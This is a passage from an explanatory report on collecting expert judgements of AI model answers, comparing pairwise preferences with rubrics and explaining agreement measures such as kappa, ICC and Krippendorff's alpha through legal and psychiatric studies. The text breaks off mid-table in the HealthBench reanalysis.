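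The instructions also raised or lowered all six qualities together. A real memo may be thorough but unclear, and a lawyer comparing it with a clear but incomplete one has to decide which fault matters more. Yang and colleagues generated some mixed answers like these and had GPT-5.4 judge them. Comparisons still did better, by 58% to 45%, but no lawyers judged these answers.

Length is a more serious problem, because the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. The lawyers were not simply choosing the longer answer, or they would have scored far above 66.9%. To see how much length mattered, the team brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 further comparisons. Each paired an excellent answer from the first round with a new, longer version of the weaker answer, written by Claude. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target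 for the new version was 3,000.

The excellent answers won 43.7% of these comparisons, down from 70.3% in the first round. Yang and colleagues assume that being longer had helped the excellent answers as much as being shorter now hurt them, and that nothing else had changed. Half of the fall, 13.3 percentage points, is then the effect associated with length, or about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. That leaves 7 points, so the excellent answers would win about 57% of the time if length favoured neither side. By Lee's rule, detecting a preference of that size takes about 540 comparisons.

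These estimates are rough because there were so few lawyers, and the share associated with length could be anywhere from 44% to 94%. Some of that share may not be bias, since a longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one leaves out, and Claude may have improved the weaker answers when it lengthened them. The follow-up tested only comparisons, so it cannot show whether rubrics would have done better or worse on the same answers.

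Rubric scores can rise with length too. Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics in *ResearchQA* to score AI systems' answers to research questions. When they removed a 250-word guideline, the best system's average answer grew from 267 to 1,431 words, and its rubric score rose from 76% to 85%. A longer answer is more likely to mention the items on a rubric.

Finally, the study tested only one rubric per task, each with between 2 and 26 criteria. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels criterion by criterion, about three-quarters of the results were ties, so most criteria did not help to separate the levels. Other lawyers might have written rubrics that separated the answers better. The result is good evidence that these rubrics ranked these answers badly, but weaker evidence about rubrics in general.

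Lawyers with four to seven years' experience chose the higher-level answer 74.3% of the time, but those with 20 years or more did so only 55.7% of the time. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance. Or senior lawyers may prefer shorter memos, or disagree with the instructions to Claude about what makes legal work excellent. If either is true, a panel of partners would teach a model something different from a panel of associates.

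Yang and colleagues do not recommend giving up rubrics. Comparisons can show that one model's memos are better than another's, but not whether the weaker model misses deadlines, cites the wrong clause or ignores the client's question. Rubric scores record such faults separately, and someone outside the project can check each mark. Yang and colleagues also did not train any models, so their study does not show which method gives a better reward signal.

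The two methods can be combined. Yang and colleagues suggest having annotators read the rubric as a guide and then compare the answers. *CriterAlign* (2026) provides some support for this, using automated judges that predict which of two pieces of code people prefer. Judges that scored each piece separately against a list of criteria were right about half the time. When a judge compared the two pieces on each criterion, accuracy rose to 61.8%. That was only 1.4 percentage points higher than when a judge compared them without any criteria, so most of the gain seems to come from comparing. A fuller version of the method reached 66.3%.

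### Matching the form to the purpose

Comparisons are the best starting point for ranking models or for training a reward model on overall quality. A project should collect several judgements on at least some pairs, and either keep the answers similar in length or test the effect of length separately. To decide whether advice is good enough to give to a client, a project needs a rubric with a minimum standard or a rating scale with a written description of each point. Rubrics are also best for finding out what a model gets wrong.

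**Ties.** Annotation guidelines usually forbid ties, according to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024). Yang and colleagues forbade them so that every vote would give as much information as possible, and told their lawyers to choose even if it felt like a coin toss. This does little harm if the only aim is to find out which answer is ahead, since random choices tend to cancel out. Forced choices matter more for a reward model, which also learns the size of the difference. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that forbidding ties distorts that size.

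Suppose a project asks 100 lawyers to compare two answers, and 30 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 see no difference. If the 60 have to choose and split evenly, A wins by 60 to 40, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score gap of 0.41. If the project leaves out those 60, A wins by 30 to 10 and the gap is 1.10. A project that records ties can decide later how to treat them. It should also offer "both bad" as a separate option, as Yifei and colleagues did, so that two dangerous answers do not look the same in the data as two excellent ones.

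**Strength of preference.** A forced choice gives correcting a spelling mistake the same weight as correcting a dangerous medical error. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that relies only on such choices can always find the best model, because the choices don't show which improvements matter most. For more than 25,000 pairs of answers, their five annotators also said how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, which they estimated added 6 to 10% to their time. The payments were hypothetical, and people may name different amounts for equally strong preferences, so the figures need adjusting for each annotator.

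A simpler option is to let annotators say "slightly better" or "much better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes how to train a reward model on these grades, with the model learning how large a score gap each grade represents. Inferring strength of preference from how quickly people answer or how far they agree is riskier. Kaufmann (2025), in *ResponseRank*, accepts that these signals can be useful but warns that they are often noisy and may reflect other things. For example, a lawyer may take ten minutes over an easy choice because the contract is long.

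**Written reasons.** A sentence of explanation can help show whether two lawyers disagree about the law, the risk or the tone. But people do not always know why they preferred something, and a lawyer swayed by length might write that the memo was "more thorough". Automated judges have a similar weakness. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, their written explanations often used general phrases from the rubric and left out the feature of the sound that the researchers had changed. A project can ask for reasons on a sample of pairs to find out what might be influencing its annotators, then test the most likely influences directly, as Yang and colleagues did with length.

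## Writing a rubric with professionals

A rubric puts the reasons into the record from the start, because experts write down what a good answer contains before anyone grades one.

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), Scale AI recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 600 finance questions and 500 law questions, with 19,356 criteria in all. Everyone in the law group had an American law degree or its foreign equivalent. The finance group needed a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. Scale AI checked their résumés and tested them before they started.

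### From question to finished rubric

In PRBench, an expert first writes a question that they, their colleagues or their clients might ask. Scale discouraged exam-style questions with no practical consequences, and encouraged experts to hint at the country or state involved. Without that hint, two lawyers could mark the same answer differently because they had different laws in mind. In about 30% of the tasks, the expert exchanges several messages with a model before asking the final question, and the rubric applies only to the answer to that question.

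The expert then writes 10 to 30 criteria and gives each one a weight. The median is 16 in finance and 17 in law. A second expert in the same field edits the rubric and sends comments to the author. Software checks the rubric against Scale's design rules, and Scale's reviewers read a random sample. Finally, an expert who did not write the task marks each criterion "agree" or "disagree" and gives a short reason.

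Other projects divide the work differently. In *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, each rubric covers six related tasks. One expert drafts the rubric and a second applies it to all six before they finalize the wording, which should expose criteria that suit some tasks but not others. Preparing 20 of these six-task sets, including case files and reference answers, took about 1,200 hours of work. In *Xpertbench* (2026), a language model drafts the rubric, experts rewrite it and weight its criteria, and another expert sends back anything below standard. This probably saves time, but experts who start from a model's list may be slow to notice what it left out.

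### The design rules

One PRBench question comes from a lawyer in New Hampshire. A police officer searched a client's house without a warrant, and the client filmed the officer from the driveway. The client now faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound. The lawyer wants the best defence strategy before trial.

The table applies Scale's main rules to this question. The bad criteria are invented, and the good ones are shortened or adapted from the PRBench rubric.

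| Rule | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: one point per criterion | Cites *Glik v. Cunniffe* and argues that the officer had no privacy in the driveway | Cites *Glik v. Cunniffe* (with the driveway argument as a separate criterion) |
| Objective: most readers would give the same yes or no | Handles the constitutional issue well | States that people have a constitutional right to record police working in public |
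| Self-contained: the grader needs no other source | Cites the leading case on recording the police | Cites *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011) |
| No overlap: each point earns credit once | Says police on duty in public have no privacy, listed beside a criterion that says the same about this officer | Says the officer had no privacy in the driveway, listed once |
| Full coverage: every important point appears | Nothing about what the client must have intended | Argues for dismissal if the indictment does not allege a knowing state of mind |

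Scale also required each criterion to be correct, since a grader who follows a false criterion faithfully will reward a false answer.

A criterion is atomic if it tests only one thing. If a criterion instead asks for both a case and an explanation, and the answer gives only the case, the grader has to guess whether that is enough. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) measured how bundled criteria affected scores in rubrics that physicians had written for a medical benchmark. They split each bundled criterion into parts, divided its points equally among them, and had the same automated grader mark the same answers again. On the affected conversations, splitting "at least one of the following" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 percentage points. Splitting "all of the following" criteria raised scores by about 19 percentage points, because answers now earned partial credit.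 The ranking of the six models did not change.

Splitting a criterion isn't always right. If either of two drugs would treat the patient, a single criterion should give full marks for naming either one. But the rubric's author should decide deliberately whether to split. A PRBench finance rubric gives +10 for stating all four steps a bank should take after a warning sign, so an answer with three earns the same on that criterion as an answer with none.

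A self-contained criterion includes the information a grader needs to apply it. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), which has an early version of these rules, rejects "Mentions the capital city of Canada" but accepts the same criterion once it names Ottawa. Naming the city saves the grader from looking it up and prevents a wrong city from earning credit. This especially helps automated graders. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's benefit, and the detailed criteria made grading only a little more consistent.

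This rule is harder to follow for legal questions, because they may have no single official answer. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, points out that German law forbids examiners from marking a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong just because it departs from the model solution. A criterion that requires one named case may penalise a lawyer who reaches the same result by relying on another. Where several authorities would suffice, the criterion can list them and accept any one.

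Even the published New Hampshire rubric seems to break the rule against overlap. At least three of its criteria give credit for some version of the argument that the officer could not expect privacy in the driveway, and two of those are worth +8 points each. An answer that makes this argument once, fully enough, could earn points for it several times.

### Weights and the score

Some criteria matter more than others, so rubric writers in PRBench give each one a whole-number weight from −10 to +10, excluding zero. They first choose one of six levels, which sets the range for the weight. Critically important criteria, which an adequate answer must meet, get +8 to +10. Important ones get +4 to +7, and optional extras get +1 to +3. Criteria for things an answer should not contain get negative weights in the same three bands, with −8 to −10 for errors that make the answer harmful or fundamentally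 invalid.

The score of an answer is

score = sum of the weights of the criteria it meets / sum of the positive weights

A perfect answer meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and scores 1. An answer with serious errors can score below zero.

In the earlier example of the tenant with the broken boiler, two lawyers agree on four criteria and on which ones each answer meets, but they weight the criteria differently.

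| Criterion | First lawyer | Second lawyer | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that withholding rent can lead to eviction | +10 | +6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recommends a dated letter asking for the repair | +6 | +8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Says that the tenant can complain to the local authority | +3 | +3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tells the tenant to stop paying rent at once | −8 | −8 | No | No | Yes |
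| **Score with the first lawyer's weights** | | | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| **Score with the second lawyer's weights** | | | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The first lawyer's positive weights add up to 19. P earns 10/19, Q earns 9/19, and R earns 19 points but loses 8, which leaves 11/19. The order is R, P, Q. The second lawyer's positive weights add up to 17, and the order becomes Q, R, P. The lawyers agree on the facts and the law, but the first thinks a tenant must above all know about the risk of eviction. The second cares most about the letter, which may get the boiler mended and will be useful evidence if it doesn't.

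A smaller difference would still reverse the order of P and Q. If the first lawyer had given the eviction warning +8 instead of +10, the warning would still count as critically important, but Q would score 0.53 and P 0.47. Two lawyers can therefore agree on how important every criterion is, to the nearest level, and still rank the answers differently.

A pairwise comparison of P and Q would probably record only that these lawyers disagree. The rubric also shows what they disagree about, but only if both lawyers choose weights independently. PRBench publishes one weight per criterion, after a second expert has reviewed and edited the first expert's work, so users of the data can't tell whether the two experts started from different weights. Asking the second expert to set weights before seeing the first expert's would take little extra time.

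**Good advice can offset a serious error.** Under the first lawyer's weights, answer R scores highest even though it tells the tenant to stop paying rent at once. The lawyer gave this error −8, which in PRBench's scheme means it makes an answer harmful or invalid, but R earns enough points for good advice elsewhere to make up the loss.

Something similar happened in a Polish study that Nagl describes, in which models wrote three judgments for an exam for members of a public-procurement appeals board. The examiners failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. An automated grader gave them 85 to 90, even though it had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. Nagl recommends defining such errors in advance and deciding how heavily to penalise them. A project could, for example, fail any answer that meets a criterion weighted −8 or below. It would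 still have to decide which errors deserve this, and Nagl notes that examiners disagree about that too. In the New Hampshire rubric, merely mentioning general defences such as suppression of evidence counts as critically detrimental, but another defence lawyer might regard the same passage as padding.

**Positive or negative wording.** The first lawyer could have replaced the fourth criterion with "Does not tell the tenant to stop paying rent at once", worth +8. The positive weights would then add up to 27, and the three answers would score 0.67, 0.63 and 0.70. Their order would stay the same, but every score would be higher. P would rise from 0.53 to 0.67 even though the answer is the same, so scores from differently worded rubrics are not directly comparable. To compare categories of criteria, Akyürek and colleagues use an adjusted score that removes this effect by measuring each answer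 from the lowest possible total.

**Better ways to set weights.** Giving every criterion the same weight avoids arguments over weights but produces worse results. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an answer that gets the capital of France wrong but scores higher than a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. They had a model compare criteria in pairs, judging which mattered more, and calculated weights from the results. Lawyers could also compare criteria in pairs, and might find it easier than choosing between +6 and +8.

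In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, experts first set each category's share of the score. The assumptions category gets 7% however many criteria it contains, so an author who lists ten small checks there cannot accidentally give it more weight.

It is harder to say when an expert's weights are wrong. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 48 rubrics by human experts and found that 10 tended to give more weight to the less essential criteria. However, a language model playing five characters decided which criteria were essential. The result is a good reason to look at those 10 rubrics again, but an expert who disagrees with a simulated panel may well be right.

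### Choosing the criteria

A rubric's author chooses which criteria to list before anyone debates their weights. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), a language model wrote three rubrics for each programming task, with the same instructions each time. Switching between these rubrics changed the scores for the same code about four times as much as regrading it with one rubric. Rubrics written by professionals with different training would probably differ at least as much, although the experiment did not test this.

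Experts may also disagree about which rubric is better. For *FinAutoRubric* (2026), three finance analysts compared machine-written rubrics with expert-written ones without being told which was which. On the 18 questions where the machine's rubric was longer, two of the analysts preferred the expert's in 13 of their 36 combined judgements, but the third never did. That looks more like a lasting difference of taste than carelessness, though three people are too few to be sure.

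The author may also choose criteria with a particular model in mind. The guidelines in *Chasing the Tail* suggest that the model should fail about half of the criteria. This makes sense for training, because a criterion that every answer meets cannot separate good answers from bad ones. But it weights the list towards that model's current weaknesses, so a low score may be weak evidence that the advice was bad overall.

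A list of criteria can also favour one acceptable approach over another. If a rubric for the tenant's question gives points for explaining how to set withheld rent aside, an answer that recommends paying the rent loses those points, even though it doesn't need the explanation. Marking the criterion "not applicable" doesn't fully solve the problem. In Nagl's example, the first step is worth four points and the second six, and a candidate defensibly concludes at the first step that the second does not arise. Scoring out of ten limits that candidate to four points, but scoring out of four gives full marks for a much shorter piece of work. Nagl suggests giving each route its own criteria, weighted so that equal performance earns equal marks, and referring answers that take an unforeseen route to a person.

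**Errors missing from the rubric.** Full coverage is the hardest rule to satisfy, because an answer can be wrong in far more ways than it can be right. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) took model answers from three medical tests and inserted one error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. An automated grader then scored the original and altered answers with the test's own rubric.

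The most common result was a tie. Even on the test where the rubrics did best, the original answer scored higher only about 60% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Criteria written for the specific question did better than general ones, but only if they mentioned the specific fact that the error altered. Even a physician who lists the correct treatment can't list every wrong number that a model might attach to it.

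Farrow and colleagues also tried checking individual claims against search results, for answers that got the same rubric score with and without inserted errors. This caught most of the inserted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong. For professional advice, a project should probably have an expert read at least a sample of high-scoring answers in full, to look for errors the rubric doesn't cover.

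**Qualities that are hard to list.** A rubric may also miss good qualities that experts can recognise but can't describe in advance. Yang and colleagues suggest this as one reason that lawyers in JudgmentBench ranked answers much better by comparing them than by using rubrics. Experienced lawyers may recognise persuasive force or strategic judgement in a memo without being able to say beforehand what it will look like. The criterion "Makes a persuasive argument" would break the rule on objectivity, and a list of the arguments that a persuasive memo should contain would miss how well the memo makes them. Collecting a few pairwise comparisons alongside the rubric would show whether experts keep preferring answers that the rubric scores lower.

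### Accepting a criterion and applying it

At the end of the PRBench process, the independent experts checked whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task, and they accepted 93.9% of the criteria. This is good evidence that the people who wrote the criteria knew their subject and wrote sensible ones. It doesn't show that the reviewers would have chosen the same criteria or weights, and a reviewer who considers criteria one at a time may not notice what is missing.

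Akyürek and colleagues also had two experts grade answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 of the tasks, marking each criterion as met or not met. The experts' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was only 0.589.

The two figures are on different scales, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. If each expert had marked half of the criteria as met, a kappa of 0.589 would mean that they gave the same mark about 79% of the time. On a typical law rubric of 17 criteria, they would disagree on three or four. Nagl reports a kappa similar to PRBench's, 0.64, between lawyers who applied yes-or-no criteria to answers about American legal research.

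Experts can accept a standard and still apply it differently, because deciding whether a criterion matters is different from deciding whether an answer meets it. Under one New Hampshire criterion, an answer earns credit if it infers that a driveway is often visible to the public. A reviewer only has to decide whether this matters to the defence, and it plainly does. A grader may have to decide whether an answer that says the client was "standing outside, in view of the street" meets the criterion. One lawyer will accept it because anyone who knows the law would see the point, while another will want the answer to draw the conclusion.

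A project can find many of these problems before grading begins by having two experts separately apply the draft rubric to a handful of real answers, including some mediocre ones. The experts discuss every criterion on which their marks differ, and can then reword it or add an example of an answer that only just meets it. If a fault appears later, Nagl advises issuing a new version of the rubric and regrading every answer on the changed criteria, so that the same standard applies to all of them.

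How much a remaining disagreement affects a score depends on which criterion it concerns. If two graders disagree about whether Q tells the tenant about the local authority, Q's score under the first lawyer's weights moves from 0.47 to 0.32. If they disagree about whether P's warning about eviction is explicit enough, P's score falls from 0.53 to zero.

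## Measuring how far experts agree

Before deciding how to handle disagreement, a project team has to measure it. The simplest measure is the percentage of items to which two experts give the same mark. But two pairs of experts can have the same percentage and still differ greatly in how well they recognise a bad answer.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two doctors separately mark 100 criteria as met or not met. They agree on 80, marking 70 as met and 10 as not met. Of the other 20, each doctor marks a different 10 as met, so each marks 80 as met in total. If two people each marked 80% of the criteria as met at random, without reading the answers, they would both choose "met" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both choose "not met" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree 68% of the time by chance.

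Kappa corrects for this luck. *Beyond kappa*, a paper on diagnostic agreement, defines expected agreement as the matches that would occur if the two raters' marks were unrelated. Then

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For these doctors, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance.

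Now suppose the doctors again agree on 80 criteria, but both mark 40 as met and 40 as not met. Each doctor has marked half of all the criteria as met, so luck would produce 50% agreement, and kappa rises to 0.60. The doctors have shown more skill here because they agreed on 40 of the 60 criteria that at least one of them marked as not met, compared with 10 of 30 before.

The effect can be much larger. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* discusses a study in which examiners gave the same yes-or-no verdict on breeding for 53 of 60 eyes (88%). Of those 53 verdicts, 52 were "yes", and kappa was only 0.18. When the verdicts were artificially balanced, with 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa was 0.77. A manager who sees a low kappa should therefore check what share of the criteria the experts marked as met.

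Some researchers use Randolph's kappa, which assumes that a guesser would pick each available option equally often. Both pairs of doctors would then score 0.60. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses this version for six physicians' ratings of answers to patients' questions. Randolph's kappa avoids very low values when nearly every answer passes, but it doesn't show that the graders had few bad answers to recognise. A Randolph's kappa of 0.74 and an ordinary kappa of 0.74 are therefore not equally good results.

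Neither version distinguishes a small disagreement from a large one. On an ordered scale, a weighted kappa can count a gap of two levels as four times as serious as a gap of one. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) used these weights when three psychiatrists independently sorted 20 online posts into four levels of suicide risk. The kappas for the three pairs were between 0.938 and 0.957, and no two psychiatrists differed by more than one level on any post. One psychiatrist had labelled all 516 posts in the collection, and nobody else labelled the other 496. The paper concludes only that clinicians other than the rubric's author can apply it.

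### Strictness and ranking

Experts who give different numbers may still rank the answers in the same order. Suppose two lawyers rate four letters to a landlord from 1 to 5. One gives them 4, 4, 5 and 5, and the other gives them 2, 2, 3 and 3. The lawyers never give a letter the same score, but they agree about which letters are better and by how much.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, can measure either kind of agreement. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each rating as the sum of an overall average, the quality of the answer, the strictness of the rater and a remainder. The remainder includes carelessness, but also any special liking a rater has for a particular answer. If A is the variance (the usual measure of spread) that comes from the answers, S the variance from strictness and E the variance of the remainder, then

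consistency ICC = A / (A + E)

agreement ICC = A / (A + S + E)

For the two lawyers, A is 0.33, S is 2 and E is 0. Their consistency ICC is 1, but their agreement ICC is only 0.14.

The right choice depends on how the project will use the ratings. A lawyer's strictness does no harm if each lawyer rates every answer to a prompt and the developer uses only each lawyer's order of the answers. It matters a great deal if a rating of 4 means that a letter may go to a client. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both figures when raters differ in strictness.

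Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It works with any number of raters and many kinds of scale, and it tolerates missing ratings, as *Rating Roulette* (2025) explains. The formula, which *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) sets out, is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

On a numerical scale, disagreement usually means the squared difference between two ratings. The lawyers always differ by 2 on the same letter, so their observed disagreement is 4. The squared difference between any two of the eight ratings, picked at random, averages 2.86. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/2.86, or −0.40.

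These two lawyers like the same letters, and their alpha is negative only because one is stricter than the other. A negative alpha therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one lawyer likes what the other dislikes. Alpha with squared differences is equivalent to an older ICC that has no separate term for strictness, according to *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), which describes software for calculating alpha. Liljequist and colleagues show that when raters differ in strictness, this older ICC falls below zero once S is larger than A multiplied by the number of raters.

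| Measure | Suited to | Effect of a constant difference in strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | Two raters choosing between categories | Lowers it |
| Consistency ICC | Numerical ratings, when only the order and the gaps matter | None |
| Agreement ICC | Numerical ratings, when the number itself matters | Lowers it |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, with some ratings missing | Lowers it, sometimes below zero |

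Both ICCs are also lower when the answers are of similar quality, because A is small. Lawyers who typically differ by half a point will have a high ICC on letters that range from terrible to excellent, but a low one on letters that are all fairly good. Testing graders on a varied sample can therefore make them look more reliable than they will be on the output of one strong model.

Published ICCs may also describe the reliability of an average of several people's ratings. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.443 and an ICC of 0.888 for the same reviewers, and attributes the gap to differences in strictness, which this ICC ignores. But the ICC is also for the reviewers' average rating, which is more reliable than one reviewer's rating because individual errors partly cancel out. A project that plans to buy one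 rating per answer needs the ICC for a single rater.

### Three psychiatrists

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether psychiatrists agree about a chatbot's answers to people with mental health problems. The team wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. For example, one user hints that an after-work routine has become more elaborate, and another admits to drinking far more than before. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, answered every message, producing 360 answers.

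Three certified psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales, trying them on practice answers and discussing their differences. Each then rated all 360 answers alone, from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each answer. The factors were severity of harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical next steps and "boundaries", which meant how clearly the answer explained the limits of an AI's role and when to seek professional help.

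The agreement ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. Under a common guideline, values below 0.40 are poor. With all the factors pooled, the ICC was 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of all three, so even the average was only fair.

Jafari and colleagues also calculated how far the three ratings of an answer typically lay from their mean. Ratings of 3, 4 and 5, for instance, lie on average 0.67 points from their mean. The psychiatrists disagreed considerably about every topic. The figure was highest for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, at 0.602, and almost as high for those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, at 0.598. It was lowest for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), at 0.461. The team emphasises the difference between suicide and ADHD, but it is only 0.137 points and could plausibly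 be as small as 0.02.

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three outlooks. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it could not. Expert B cared most about whether the user would seek help, because a safe but cold answer might make someone close the chat and not try again. Expert C emphasised culture and circumstances, because advice that works in one community may be wrong in another, and a model lacks information about how isolated a user is or whom they can turn to.

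These outlooks led to very different ratings for boundaries. Expert C gave a high rating only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that A rated 4.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent clinical philosophies rather than error, and that more calibration would not remove it unless someone gave up a defensible view. This is partly convincing for boundaries, because C's ratings were far too regular to be careless and C's explanation fits them.

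### Outlook, strictness or wording

The negative alpha for boundaries, −0.203, is weaker evidence than it seems for Jafari and colleagues' interpretation that when one psychiatrist scored high, others systematically scored low. C scored nearly everything low, and a constant gap between raters is enough to make alpha negative, as it did for the two lawyers.

The published averages show that the raters differed enough in strictness to make alpha negative. The averages were 3.82 for rater A, 3.54 for B and 2.13 for C, which gives a strictness variance of about 0.82. With three raters, alpha on squared differences is negative unless the variance from the answers is more than a third of that, or 0.27. An ICC of 0.087 means that the answers account for 8.7% of the total variance, so the total would have to exceed 3.1. The highest possible variance on a scale from 1 to 5 is 4, when half the ratings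 are 1 and half are 5. Ratings that consist largely of C's 2s and A's 3s, 4s and 5s cannot come close to 3.1. Three other factors also had negative alphas, but these were close enough to zero that chance could explain the sign.

The wording of the scale may also have caused some of the disagreement. The scale describes a 2 on boundaries as an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 clearly states the AI's role and recommends professional care when needed. An answer that has no disclaimer, avoids diagnosis and sensibly recommends a doctor fits neither description. C seems to have rated such answers on the missing disclaimer, and A on the recommendation.

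If the rubric had split this factor into two yes-or-no criteria, one for the disclaimer and one for the recommendation, A and C might have given almost identical marks. They would still have disagreed about how many points a disclaimer deserves. That is a real difference of values, but much narrower than a general disagreement about what good boundaries are.

With only three raters, each outlook is also represented by just one person, so the study can't show whether other psychiatrists who put safety first would rate like A, or whether A is simply lenient. The researchers searched the interviews for explanations of patterns they had already found in the ratings, and people can give a coherent account of a choice they made for other reasons. Jafari and colleagues' statement that C saw the most potential for harm shouldn't count as evidence of C's coherence, because a high harm rating is bad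 in their results section but good in their rubric.

The ICCs may be low partly because the answers were similar in quality. On the six factors unrelated to harm, every psychiatrist's average was between 3.5 and 4.5, except C's averages for boundaries and empathy. If four capable models mostly wrote decent answers, the psychiatrists had little difference in quality to agree about. Agreement also depended on which model wrote the answer. On boundaries, the ratings lay 0.921 points from their average for GPT-5 and 0.758 for Grok-4, so the level of agreement measured on one model may not hold for another.

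Clinicians can agree much better than this, even about suicide. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users with varying levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. They used a form with 30 specific items and instructions for each. Alpha was 0.77.

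The clinicians all worked for the same company, had training beforehand and received feedback after every 30 conversations. This may have clarified the rubric or taught them to conform, which is the danger Jafari and colleagues see in longer calibration. The three clinicians were still not unanimous on about 25% of the ratings. When two of them differed, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". Under the rubric, the worst item determines the rating for the whole aspect, so two clinicians who disagree about a single item can end up at opposite ends of the scale.

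More detailed ratings do not always increase agreement. Bologna and colleagues had physicians rate some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence. Agreement on correctness was higher for sentences (Randolph's kappa was about 0.9, compared with 0.74 for whole answers), but agreement on relevance was much lower (about 0.3, compared with 0.71). A physician can check a fact in one sentence, but may need the whole answer to see whether that sentence is relevant. Agreement on whether an answer communicated the risks was low with both methods, probably because the physicians had to think of warnings that the answer should have contained.

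### The HealthBench reanalysis

A much larger body of medical judgements seems to show that it hardly matters which physician does the grading. HealthBench is a test of AI models' answers to medical questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements that 186 physicians made to check the test's grading. In each case, physicians read a question and an answer and marked one criterion as met or not met. There were 29,511 cases and 34 criteria, and 94% of the cases had exactly two graders.

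The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, any two clinicians agreed on 83% of the ratings, not much more than the physicians' 77.5%. The clinicians' alpha was twice as high as the physicians' kappa, mainly because they used four categories fairly evenly, so chance would have produced only 28% agreement.

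Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated where the variation in the marks came from. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, since answers meet some criteria far more often than others. Differences in how lenient physicians were overall accounted for only 2.4%. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns reduced the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. The remaining 81.8% of the variation came from neither source.

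The 81.8% includes variation that is not due to disagreement. Suppose one answer tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another does not. Two physicians both mark the criterion "advises emergency care" as met for the first answer and not met for the second. They agree completely, but the difference between the marks still counts towards the 81.8% because the criterion and the physicians are the same for both answers.

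With two graders per case, the published disagreement rate of 22.5% implies a variance within cases of about 0.11, compared with a total of 0.18. By this rough estimate, about 60% of the variation is disagreement between physicians who saw the same case, after setting aside their general leniency. About 20% is real differences between answers to which the same criterion applied. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the whole 81.8% as some kind of disagreement, which overstates the disagreement by roughly a third.

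Attempts to predict which cases would cause disagreement had little success. None of the 300 pairs of medical specialties compared differed significantly in how often physicians disagreed. A program that used numerical summaries of the text predicted disagreement no better than chance. Disagreement was most common for answers of middling quality, but this is partly arithmetic, because an answer can receive a middling share of passes only if some physicians pass it and others don't.

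Missing information was the most useful clue. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had made a separate group judgement about what kind of uncertainty the question involved.

| Type of question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
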